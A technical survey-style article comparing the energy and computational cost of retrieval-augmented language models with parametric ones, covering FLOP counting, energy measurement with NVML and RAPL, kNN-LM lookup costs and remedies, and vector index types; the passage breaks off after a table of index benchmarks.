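# Energy and computational cost of retrieval-augmented language models compared with parametric models

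## Parametric and retrieval-augmented models, and how their cost is measured

A parametric language model generates text from its trained weights and the prompt alone. A retrieval-augmented model also searches an external document store while it runs and uses what it finds. Retrieval saves training because new knowledge can go into the store instead of the weights, but it adds work to every answer. Whether the saving outweighs the added work depends on the task, the hardware and the number of answers. It also depends on whether the comparison measures arithmetic operations, time or energy, since a design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

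### How the two kinds of model work

Parametric and retrieval-augmented models generate text in the same way. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step combines every position with the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Most of the computation in both steps is multiplication by large tables of weights, also called parameters, which are learned in training. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

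*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) represents a parametric model as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where the output $y$ depends only on the input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$. In a retrieval-augmented model, a retriever first uses $x$ to find relevant text $z$ in an external datastore, and the model then computes $y = f_\theta(x, z)$.

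The search usually uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, with similar texts close together. A small model called the encoder computes an embedding for every passage in the datastore ahead of time and for each query as it arrives. A data structure called an index is then used to find the passages nearest the query without comparing the query with all of them.

Designs differ most in how often they search. The kNN-LM looks up similar stored contexts before every token and mixes the tokens that followed them into its own prediction. Other models search once every few tokens, an interval called the retrieval stride. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system usually searches once per question and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 lookups with the kNN-LM, 30 with a stride of ten, and usually one with RAG.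 Asai and colleagues note that more frequent retrieval tends to improve the output but requires more computation. They also point out that token-level lookup needs a much larger index, with one embedding for each token in the datastore rather than one for each passage.

Retrieval-augmented models today usually do one lookup per question. In 2024, Asai and colleagues still described retrieval as little used outside knowledge-heavy tasks such as question answering. By November 2026, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, called RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack. In the newest systems, a model acting as an agent decides during the task whether to search, what to search for and how many times. The model still has to read the text that each search returns.

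### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Most estimates use two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, with 2N to run the model forward and 4N to work backward through the layers and find how each weight should change.

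For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rules give about 16 billion FLOPs per token to run it and 48 billion to train it. Training on a trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, as many as running the trained model over three trillion tokens. A 100-token question with a 200-token answer takes 4.8 trillion FLOPs. If a retriever adds 1,000 tokens of passages to the prompt, the total rises to 20.8 trillion, more than four times as much, excluding the search itself.

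The rules omit the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could safely drop it because their contexts were 1,024 tokens long. As a share of 2N, their formula puts it at the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. At a width of 4,096, as in Llama-3-8B, a context of 4,096 tokens adds about a twelfth, and one of roughly 49,000 tokens doubles the total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a further term for the vocabulary, which matters mainly in small models. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, N must be the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion for each token, so it needs about 6.6 billion FLOPs per token.

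### Reading and writing

A fourfold rise in arithmetic need not mean a fourfold rise in time or energy, because a model processes its prompt and generates its answer differently. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it then generates the answer one token at a time. The KV cache keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step.

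Prefill and decode differ in how much arithmetic the processor does for each byte it fetches from memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and they must be moved from memory to the arithmetic units. In prefill, the weights are fetched once for all the tokens in the prompt, so the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit. In decode, they are fetched again for each new token, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured about 95 FLOPs per byte moved in prefill and about 8 in decode for the feed-forward steps of Llama-3-8B.

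In their timings of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU), reading a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds. By the 2N rule, that is about 210 trillion FLOPs per second, two thirds of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. Writing took about 45 milliseconds per token, or 1.4 trillion FLOPs per second, less than half a percent of the peak.

Retrieved passages lengthen the prompt, so most of the computation they directly add happens during prefill, the stage that uses the hardware efficiently. They also lengthen the KV cache, which the processor has to reread for every token it generates. Operators can ease the memory bandwidth limit in decode by batching, or running several users' requests together so that the processor loads the weights once for all of them.

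### Measuring energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is one joule, and one watt for one hour is one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. When power varies, software adds up the energy used over many short intervals. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a server drew 1,375 watts while it generated 1,494 tokens per second, or 0.92 joules per token.

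Most published figures start from NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, which lets software read a GPU's sensors. NVIDIA's documentation for *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_power_usage* defines the power reading as that of the GPU and its associated circuitry, such as its memory. A second call returns a running total of energy, so a program can calculate the energy a job used by subtracting the value at the start from the value at the end. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, prefer the running total because the power reading on their GPUs is averaged over a second, which hides shorter changes. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and its successor, the H100, the power reading covers only 25% of the running time.

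The counterpart for central processors (CPUs) and main memory is Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which Intel introduced in 2011. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (Diamond and Stoico, 2026) describes RAPL as a set of counters that accumulate energy in microjoules and update about every millisecond. Separate counters cover the whole processor package, the cores, the parts outside the cores, and the memory. Existing tools slowed the program under test by between 0.25% and 46.75% when they read the counters a thousand times per second, but the slowdown is normally negligible at one reading per second.

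RAPL is less reliable on some processors than on others. *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) found that RAPL values on AMD's Zen 2 chips came from a model instead of a measurement, that there was no memory counter, and that the readings missed part of the energy used for memory access. This gap is a particular problem for measuring retrieval. When Wang and colleagues searched an 18-gigabyte knowledge base on CPUs, the most demanding step was comparing embeddings, and memory bandwidth limited its speed.

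A GPU reading omits the CPU, main memory, fans and power supply. Luo and colleagues compared NVML with sensors for the whole server, which held two Blackwell GPUs, and found that GPU readings missed 41–45% of the energy. During coding tasks the GPUs drew 56% of the power, the CPUs 24% and main memory 1%, and the rest went to fans, conversion losses and other parts. This was one server with two large CPUs, and other machines will differ. No fixed correction is likely to work everywhere. When *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used regression to predict total energy from NVML readings, the average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model. Retrieval-augmented systems often search on the CPU, so a GPU-only comparison leaves out some of the work that retrieval adds.

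Data centres also use energy for cooling and power delivery. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the energy of the whole data centre divided by that of its computing equipment. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites an average of about 1.56. Using Luo and colleagues' figure for the GPU share of server energy, 100 joules measured at the GPU would be about 180 at the server and 280 at that average data centre. Spare machines also use energy while idle. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, including host machines, idle capacity and data-centre overhead. A narrower method, similar to those common in earlier studies, gave 0.10 watt-hours. Both figures exclude training.

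The most important figure for RAG is the share of an answer's energy that goes into processing the prompt, and measurements of it disagree. On one A100, Wang and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens and found that the energy of a 256-token answer stayed at about 440 joules, while each generated token added 1.72 joules. These figures cover GPU energy, with idle power subtracted. Power was sampled every tenth of a second, which is poorly suited to measuring prompt processing because that step may last only a fraction of a second.

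Vellaisamy and colleagues used the running energy total to split a job's energy use into a fixed part, mostly for reading and setup, and a part that grows with each written token. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 GPU with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. The batch took 1.19 kilojoules when each answer had 10 tokens and 5.93 when each had 512. The difference implies a fixed part of about 1.1 kilojoules, as much energy as writing 116 tokens per request. In that setting, a prompt token used at most about a thirty-fifth as much energy as a written one, but a retriever can easily add thousands of prompt tokens.

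### Why the measures disagree

A job that needs more FLOPs can still have lower latency (the time to a finished answer). Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B on one A100 with a 64-token prompt and a 128-token answer, then with a 4,096-token prompt and a 16-token answer. By the 2N rule, the second job needs 21 times as much arithmetic, but it finished in about 2 seconds, while the first took nearly 6.

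Energy use can change even when the amount of arithmetic or the running time does not. As the load on Luo and colleagues' server rose from 1 to 16 requests per second, batching cut the energy per generated token from 2.96 to 0.92 joules, although the arithmetic done with the weights stayed the same for each token. In another test, capping each GPU at 400 watts reduced GPU power without slowing generation, because memory was already limiting the speed. Energy per token can also be misleading on its own. In the H200 runs, increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per generated token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, while the energy for the whole batch rose fivefold. Energy per finished answer is therefore a safer measure for comparing designs.

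A fair comparison also requires equally good answers. Adding retrieval to a model nearly always increases the computation and energy it uses, because the model does everything it did before and more. But other ways to get better answers, such as using a larger model, also require more computation and energy. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval answers as well as a 70-billion-parameter model without it. The smaller model needs the 20.8 trillion FLOPs calculated above, plus the computation for the search, while the larger one needs 42 trillion for a question and answer of the same length. Experiments are needed to establish whether the answers are equally good, and many studies of computation and energy use never check. *RAGMark* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, scores answers against reference answers, measures time and energy, and includes runs without retrieval as a baseline.

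### Costs paid once and costs paid per answer

The total energy of a system over Q answers is $E_{\text{once}} + Q \times E_{\text{answer}}$. Tang and colleagues divide RAG the same way, into an offline stage that builds the index and online stages that reuse it for every query.

| Cost | When it falls due | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | Once per version of the model | Parameters and training tokens (about 6N FLOPs per token in full training) |
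| Building the datastore | Once, then again for new or changed documents | Amount of text and size of the encoder |
| Search | At every lookup | Size of the datastore, type of index, number of lookups |
| Reading (prefill) | Every answer | Parameters and prompt tokens, retrieved passages included |
| Writing (decode) | Every answer | Parameters and answer tokens, with memory traffic as the limit |

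A parametric model incurs the costs in the first row and the last two rows of the table. A retrieval-augmented model incurs all five, though it can often use an existing model without further training. Keeping the index in memory is a separate, continuous cost. An index of 9.2 million passages, with 768 numbers per passage at two bytes each, fills about 14 gigabytes and must stay in memory for fast search, even when there are no queries. This adds very little to the cost of each answer on a busy service but can be a large share of the total on a quiet one.

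## Looking up a datastore before every token

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the kNN-LM in *Generalization through Memorization*. It is useful for studying how much time and energy searching takes because it searches a datastore before every token. The prompt stays the same length and there are no extra model calls, so nearly all the added time and energy goes into the lookups.

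### How a kNN-LM makes a prediction

Building the datastore requires a trained model and a collection of text. The model runs over the text once, and at each position it computes a vector that represents the context, meaning the text before that position. The software stores this vector, called the key, together with the token that actually comes next, called the value. If $f(c_i)$ is the vector for context $c_i$ and $w_i$ is the next token, the datastore is

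$$(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{V}) = \{(f(c_i), w_i)\}$$

with one entry for each token of the text.

The vectors come from inside the language model, so a kNN-LM needs no separate encoder. Khandelwal and colleagues tried taking them from several points in its last layer. The 1,024-number vector that enters the feed-forward step worked best, cutting perplexity on the validation text from 17.96 to 16.06. The layer's final output cut it only to 17.07.

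To predict the token after a new context $x$, the model runs as usual. It produces its own probabilities, $p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$, and the vector $f(x)$. An index then finds the $k$ stored keys closest to $f(x)$, with $k$ = 1,024 in the main experiments. These neighbours supply a second set of probabilities. A neighbour whose key lies at squared distance $d_j$ from $f(x)$ gets the weight $e^{-d_j}$, and the probability of a token $y$ is its share of the total weight:

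$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, v_j = y} e^{-d_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

The upper sum covers only the neighbours whose value $v_j$ is the token $y$, and the lower sum covers all 1,024. A token therefore gets a high probability if many neighbours have it as their value, or if a few very close ones do. A token that none of the neighbours has gets zero. The last step mixes the two sets:

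$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed number that the researchers tune on validation text. In this experiment the best value was 0.25.

One of the paper's examples is a passage about a singer whose first operatic role was Micaela in Bizet's *Carmen*, cut off just before the opera's title. The plain model gave "Carmen" a probability of 16.7%. The neighbours included other sentences in which "Carmen" follows "Bizet's", and together they gave it 62.4%. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the combined probability is 28.1%.

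The model in these experiments had 247 million parameters. Its training text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, and Khandelwal and colleagues built the datastore from the same text. The lookups lowered perplexity on the test text from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the model had already trained on every entry in the datastore. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct tokens, so that mean rose by about 16%.

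The gain required no further training, but it did need some one-off work. The model first had to process the whole text, and building the index of 103 million entries then took about two hours on a single CPU. By the rules of 2N FLOPs per token for running a model and 6N for training it, processing the text takes a third as much compute as training on it once. The real share was probably nearer two thirds, because the windows of text overlapped and the model processed most tokens twice.

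Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether lookups can replace training. They trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, which reached a test perplexity of 19.59, and another on 2.87 billion tokens, which reached 15.17. When the first model could search a datastore made from all 2.87 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than that of the model trained on them. If the batches were the same size, retrieval saved about half the training computation, because the larger run used about thirty times as many tokens but only twice as many training steps (572,000 against 286,000). However, each prediction had to search a datastore of 2.87 billion entries.

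### The arithmetic of one lookup

The index groups the 103 million keys into 4,096 clusters and searches only the 32 whose centres are closest to the query. If the clusters were equal in size, a lookup would scan 32/4,096 of the keys, or about 800,000. Each key is compressed to a 64-byte code, so that is about 50 megabytes of data. But clusters vary in size, and queries are more likely to fall near large ones, so a lookup probably scans more than this.

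In each lookup, comparing the query with the 4,096 cluster centres takes about 8 million operations. To estimate the distance to a compressed key, the software uses each of the key's 64 bytes to pick a number from a table and adds up the results. Doing this for 800,000 keys takes about 51 million additions. The total is around 60 million operations, while the 247-million-parameter model needs roughly 0.5 billion FLOPs per token. Counting operations alone, a lookup should add only about an eighth to the computation for each prediction.

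In practice the lookup adds much more, partly because lookups share little data. The next token has a different context and may need different clusters, so the processor often has to fetch another 50 megabytes. A lookup does about one addition per byte, while prefill can do dozens of FLOPs for each byte moved because many tokens share the model's weights.

The hardware matters too. Many systems keep the index in main memory and search it on the CPU, which has less memory bandwidth and fewer parallel units than a GPU. *VectorLiteRAG* (2025) found that a GPU could search a clustered index nearly ten times as fast as an optimised CPU method. But an index on the GPU takes up memory that the language model could otherwise use for its KV cache, which reduces the number of requests the model can handle at once.

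The scan also grows with the datastore. With 2.87 billion entries and the same 4,096 clusters, each lookup would scan about 1.4 gigabytes, 28 times as much as with WikiText-103. An index with more clusters can reduce the amount scanned, at some risk of missing good neighbours.

### Measured speeds and three remedies

He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured the slowdown with one NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU running the language model and 32 CPU cores (AMD EPYC 7282, 1.5 GHz) searching the index. They used the same model, text and index settings as Khandelwal and colleagues. The test measured how fast the system could assign probabilities to existing text. For the model, this resembles prefill, so it is faster than generating new text.

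The plain model processed 3,847 tokens per second (0.26 milliseconds per token), and the kNN-LM processed 277 (3.61 milliseconds per token). The search therefore took about 3.35 milliseconds per token, or 93% of the kNN-LM's time.

Memory bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain this. Scanning 50 megabytes in 3.35 milliseconds is about 15 gigabytes per second, and server memory can usually deliver several times that. CPU processing seems to matter too. If all 32 cores were busy, each was looking up and adding one table value about every three clock cycles. *RAGO* (2025), a study of how to run RAG systems efficiently, models search time as limited by both the processing speed of each core and memory bandwidth.

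Reading vectors from disk can make the search far slower. The compressed codes for WikiText-103 take up about 6.6 gigabytes, while the original vectors take up about 200. In tests by He and colleagues, approximate distances calculated from the codes gave a perplexity of 16.65. The original result of 16.12 used exact distances, which require the full vectors of all 1,024 neighbours. Reading these from disk for each prediction reduced the speed to below one token per second. The vectors total only 2 megabytes, but they are scattered across the disk. Better engineering might reduce the delay, as He and colleagues note.

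He and colleagues then tested three ways to reduce the computation needed for the search. The first was to skip lookups that are unlikely to help. On the validation text, the neighbours gave the correct token a lower probability than the model did 61% of the time, so the lookup made those predictions worse. They trained a small network to set $\lambda$ separately for each token, using information such as the model's confidence and how many different tokens had followed the last few words in the training text. The system then skipped the lookups with the lowest $\lambda$. Skipping half of all lookups nearly doubled the speed and left perplexity almost unchanged.

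The second remedy was to shrink the datastore. Entries with similar contexts and the same next token are largely redundant. Merging them, and recording how many entries each merged entry replaced, removed 40% of the entries with a small increase in perplexity. A more elaborate method, which replaced groups of entries with their average, kept 20% of the datastore but performed worse than the model without retrieval.

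The third was to shorten the vectors from 1,024 numbers to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This was the most effective single change, and it also improved perplexity slightly. Shortening the vectors to fewer than 256 numbers made the predictions clearly worse.

| Version | Tokens per second | Search time per token (ms) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
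| Plain model | 3,847 | 0 | 18.66 |
| kNN-LM with approximate distances | 277 | 3.35 | 16.65 |
| Half the lookups skipped | 530 | 1.63 | 16.67 |
| 40% of entries merged away | 446 | 1.98 | 16.86 |
| Vectors shortened to 512 numbers | 991 | 0.75 | 16.40 |
| All three remedies | 1,835 | 0.29 | 16.67 |

The search times in the table are the total time per token minus the 0.26 milliseconds the plain model takes. Halving the length of the vectors made the search more than four times as fast, although the reduction in bytes scanned would account for at most a doubling in speed. The 50-megabyte estimate therefore indicates the size of the task but is a poor predictor of its exact running time.

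With all three remedies, the kNN-LM processed 1,835 tokens per second, 6.6 times as many as before. The search became nearly 12 times as fast, but the model's own computation took the same amount of time. The system still ran at less than half the speed of the plain model.

The slowdown also depends on the size of the language model, because a larger model spends more time on each token and a search of the same length adds proportionally less. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a kNN-LM with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about six times as large as the one in the 2021 tests, and found that it took 2.17 times as long as the plain model on biomedical text. Qwen2.5-32B needs 45 milliseconds per token on an A100, so a search of 3.35 milliseconds would add only about 7%. Batching would raise that share, because each request still needs its own search.

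### Following pointers instead of searching again

*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (Alon, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RetoMaton, which saves searches by reusing the results of earlier ones. Each datastore entry has a pointer to the entry that came next in the original text. Suppose a search for the context "The U.S." finds an entry whose next token is "president", and the model then writes "president". That entry's pointer leads to the entry for "The U.S. president", which is likely to be a good neighbour for the next prediction, and the software can reach it without another search.

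With pointers alone, the system could only follow passages word for word. Alon and colleagues therefore grouped the 103 million entries into a million clusters, and entries in the same cluster share their pointers. This lets the system move from one document to another when their contexts are similar. It follows many paths at once and runs a new search when too few of them still match the text.

The system still has to compare the current context with the entries it reaches, up to 1,024 per token. That means reading about 2 megabytes of full vectors instead of scanning 50 megabytes of codes. For their timing tests, Alon and colleagues kept the full vectors in main memory, because reading them from disk would have cancelled much of the benefit.

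On WikiText-103, RetoMaton skipped 81% of searches without raising perplexity above that of the ordinary kNN-LM. When it searched before every token and also used the pointers, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08. Some of this success comes from repetition in the data. In one case, RetoMaton followed a passage of more than 200 tokens that appeared almost unchanged in two articles about silent films.

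How much time RetoMaton saves depends on whether the search runs on a CPU or a GPU. With a CPU index, the share of time saved was close to the share of searches skipped. With a GPU index, searches were already fast and managing the pointers and clusters took a noticeable part of the time, so RetoMaton saved time only after skipping about 32% of searches. Skipping 81% would save roughly half the running time.

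### Estimating the energy

Direct measurements of a kNN-LM's energy use are hard to find, and none of the studies above reports one. The speeds reported by He and colleagues and the rated power of their hardware allow a rough estimate. An EPYC 7282 has 16 cores and is rated at 120 watts, so 32 cores imply two chips and 240 watts. The RTX 3090 is rated at 350 watts.

A low estimate counts each device's power only while it is working. The plain model then uses 350 watts for 0.26 milliseconds, or 0.09 joules per token. The search uses 240 watts for 3.35 milliseconds, or another 0.80 joules, which brings the kNN-LM to about 0.9 joules per token. A high estimate assumes that the GPU and both CPUs draw full power the whole time, so the plain model uses 0.15 joules per token and the kNN-LM uses 2.1.

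By these estimates, lookups multiply the energy per token by about 10 to 14. Together, the three remedies reduce the kNN-LM's energy use to between 0.16 and 0.32 joules per token, about twice that of the plain model. The figures leave out main memory, fans and power supply losses. Chips also often draw less than their rated power, especially while waiting for data, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values.

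The same method gives a rough estimate of the one-off energy needed to build the datastore. Two hours of index building at 120 watts uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours. At the plain model's measured speed, processing the 103 million tokens would take 7.4 hours on the RTX 3090 and use 2.6 kilowatt-hours. The total, about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, is enough for roughly 13 million lookups at 0.80 joules each. A service that wrote 300-token answers would make that many lookups in about 42,000 answers. In a busy service, lookups would soon use far more energy than building the datastore did.

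### What the lookups improve

Lower perplexity is the main evidence in favour of the kNN-LM, but it does not guarantee better writing or more correct answers. One reason is that the mixing formula can raise the correct token's probability by a much larger factor than it can lower it. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the worst lookup finds no neighbour with the correct token and cuts that token's probability by a quarter. In contrast, one test passage about the Gallipoli campaign closely matched a passage in Khandelwal and colleagues' datastore. The plain model gave the correct next word a probability of 2.5%, the neighbours gave it 99.5%, and the mixture gave it about 27%, more than ten times the plain model's figure. A few gains this large can lower average perplexity even if most predictions get slightly worse.

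*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Lookups reduced perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but they lowered the probability of the correct token in 58% of cases. The researchers also had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages by 150 tokens each, with and without retrieval. Automatic measures of quality gave mixed results. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version written without retrieval 51% of the time.

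The editors often disagreed, and 135 judgements are too few to rule out a small difference in either direction, but the results show nothing like the large improvement in perplexity. The study also found that the neighbours became less reliable as the text grew longer. Perplexity tests use human writing as queries, whereas during generation the queries come from the model's own text, which may drift away from anything in the datastore. Each lookup uses about the same energy however long the text is, so later lookups may provide less benefit per unit of energy.

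The tests on GPT-2 are weak evidence about larger models. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a datastore of 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia. With Llama-3-8B, lookups reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 9.70 to 9.32. A datastore of mathematics textbooks made predictions on Wikipedia worse, so the gain depended on a close match between the stored text and the task.

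Lookups often helped a little with sentiment and topic classification, which depend mainly on recognising patterns. They usually made results slightly worse on reasoning tasks. With the news and Wikipedia datastore, Llama-3-8B's score on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems fell from 45.7 to 44.3. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one passage, it fell from 25.1 to 24.5. On another set of factual questions, it rose from 23.6 to 24.0. Many of these differences are under one point, so the results are better evidence that lookups don't help reasoning than that they seriously harm it.

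Geng and colleagues also tested perfect retrieval by ensuring that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA, perplexity on the answers dropped from 158 to 8, but the score rose only from about 25 to 50. The model often failed to use the correct answer that the search had found. Multi-step questions show why. In one, the task was to name an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. In the ordinary test, the plain model answered correctly, but the search found text about *Stargate* actors in general and the kNN-LM chose the wrong one.

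Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that lookups help most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more rare tokens. Lookups reduced perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68 on this text, compared with a drop from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test text.

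The benefit came mainly from common tokens. For tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the 117-million-token datastore, the neighbours gave a lower average probability than the model did. For example, "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, appeared six times. Where it was the correct token, the model gave it an average probability of 32% and the neighbours gave it 3%.

Rare tokens are hard to find in a datastore. When a token appeared fewer than ten times, more than half of the searches failed to return it among 1,024 neighbours. Its entries tended to be scattered among those of other tokens, and compression distorted their vectors more. These results are limited because Nishida and colleagues compared ordinary averages of probability, while perplexity depends on ratios. A lookup that raises a probability from 0.1% to 10% barely changes the average but greatly improves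 perplexity. Some rare tokens may therefore benefit more than the averages indicate.

The critics' results don't rule out a better kNN-LM. Their datastores held between about 100 million and 610 million tokens, while Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity was still falling at 3 billion. Geng and colleagues think a larger datastore is unlikely to improve reasoning, though not impossible. Most of the tests also used a fixed $\lambda$ chosen for low perplexity. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* proposes using the neighbours only when they give a confident prediction. This could also save energy if the system can decide which searches to skip before running them, as the small network of He and colleagues does. Lookups also help much more when the text is unlike the model's training data. They cut a news-trained model's perplexity on legal documents from about 106 to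 12, although fine-tuning lowered it further.

A system can get part of the perplexity gain without any search. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the datastore with a trained table of weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The table used the same vector from inside the last layer that a kNN-LM uses for its search, and it recovered about 55% of the improvement. With 33,000 rows of 1,024 numbers, it needs about 68 million FLOPs per token, close to the 60 million operations of a lookup. But this is a matrix multiplication, which a GPU does efficiently, and the table is small enough to stay in GPU memory. Later designs train a whole network to imitate the neighbours, although *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) notes that preparing the network's training data still requires an index and many searches.

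A datastore lets users trace a prediction back to its source, an advantage that trained replacements lose. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) developed this use of token-level retrieval by copying longer stretches of text from the datastore into the answer. On factual questions and biographies, between 33.2% and 95.5% of the generated tokens came from an identifiable passage, depending on the model and settings. The extra energy may be worthwhile for users who need to check sources that closely, even if the answers are no more accurate.

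## Searching a large datastore, and how often to search it

Unlike the kNN-LM, most retrieval-augmented models store one vector per passage instead of one per token. With 100-token passages, the same text needs a hundredth of the entries, so a datastore can hold far more text. Searching can still take most of the running time if the datastore is large or the model searches often. The total energy used depends on the number of searches and the energy per search, which varies with the type of index. Each extra search also requires the model to process its prompt again.

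### Four ways to find the nearest vectors

Take a datastore of 100 million passages, each with a vector of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors fill 307 gigabytes.

Exact search compares the query with every vector, which takes about 154 billion operations and reads all 307 gigabytes. For the search to be fast, the vectors must stay in memory. Exact search never misses a neighbour and needs no index. Liang, Wenz and colleagues (2025, *Athena*) timed it over Wikipedia, split into 100-token passages, on a 40-core AMD processor. With 1,536 numbers per vector, a search took 4.6 seconds on a lightly loaded machine. When 40 clients searched at once, the average wait was 156 seconds.

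Exact search makes more sense for small collections. *Athena* includes a test on a text of about a million tokens, where building a graph index took 548 milliseconds and cut the time per search from 17.5 to 0.4 milliseconds. At that rate, the index takes about 32 searches to save as much time as it took to build. Exact search is therefore faster overall for a document that someone uploads, asks a few questions about and then discards.

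Larger datastores need approximate search, which examines only some of the vectors. The usual measure of its accuracy is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search returns. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) points out that most approximate methods guarantee no particular recall, so engineers measure it on sample queries. Even when average recall is high, results for individual queries can be badly wrong. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) used indexes with an average recall of 0.99 to test queries that computed summaries over the search results. Up to 27% of these queries gave a different answer than they did with exact search.

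One approximate method is the inverted file index (IVF), the clustered index from the kNN-LM tests, which scans only the clusters closest to the query. *RAGO* estimates the data scanned per search as

$$B \approx N \times b \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of vectors, $b$ the bytes per vector and $p$ the fraction scanned. If the index has 16,384 clusters and scans 64 of them, $p$ is about 0.4%, and a search of the example datastore reads 1.2 gigabytes instead of 307. All the vectors still have to stay in memory, because the next query may need any cluster. The search misses neighbours that fall in clusters it skips. Scanning more clusters raises recall and takes proportionally more work.

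A graph index links each vector to others nearby. The most common type, the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), has several layers. The top layer holds a few widely spaced vectors, and the bottom layer holds all of them. A search starts at the top, repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the query, then drops a layer and continues. It keeps a list of the best candidates so far, and a longer list means more comparisons and higher recall. The search computes far fewer distances than a cluster scan, but it can miss a near neighbour if the links it follows don't lead there. Both the vectors and the links must stay in memory. When Liang and colleagues restricted the memory available to a graph index, searches became more than a hundred times slower.

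Compression, or quantization, makes the vectors smaller and can be combined with clusters or graphs. Scalar quantization rounds each number to fit in one byte or less. Product quantization cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each with the number of the closest entry in a small table. Both make the distances less precise, so some true neighbours drop out of the results. In *Hermes*, Shen, Umar and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in a cluster index. Reducing the vectors from 3,072 bytes to 768, or one byte per number, lowered recall only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.942. Further compression lowered it much more, to 0.748 at half a byte per number and 0.585 with product quantization to 256 bytes.

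### A datastore of 100 million passages

*Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (Shen, Umar and colleagues, 2024) compared three indexes on 100 million passages of 100 tokens each from the web collection Common Crawl. The searches ran on 32 cores of an Intel Xeon Silver 4316, in batches of 8 to 256 queries.

| Index | Size (GB) | Recall | Time per batch (s) | Searches per second |
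|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, one byte per number | 166 | 0.87 | 0.31–0.81 | 25–319 |
| Clusters, one byte per number | 71 | 0.86 | 0.17–1.72 | 47–148 |
| Clusters, product quantization | 23 | 0.61 | 0.29–2.19 | 27–116 |

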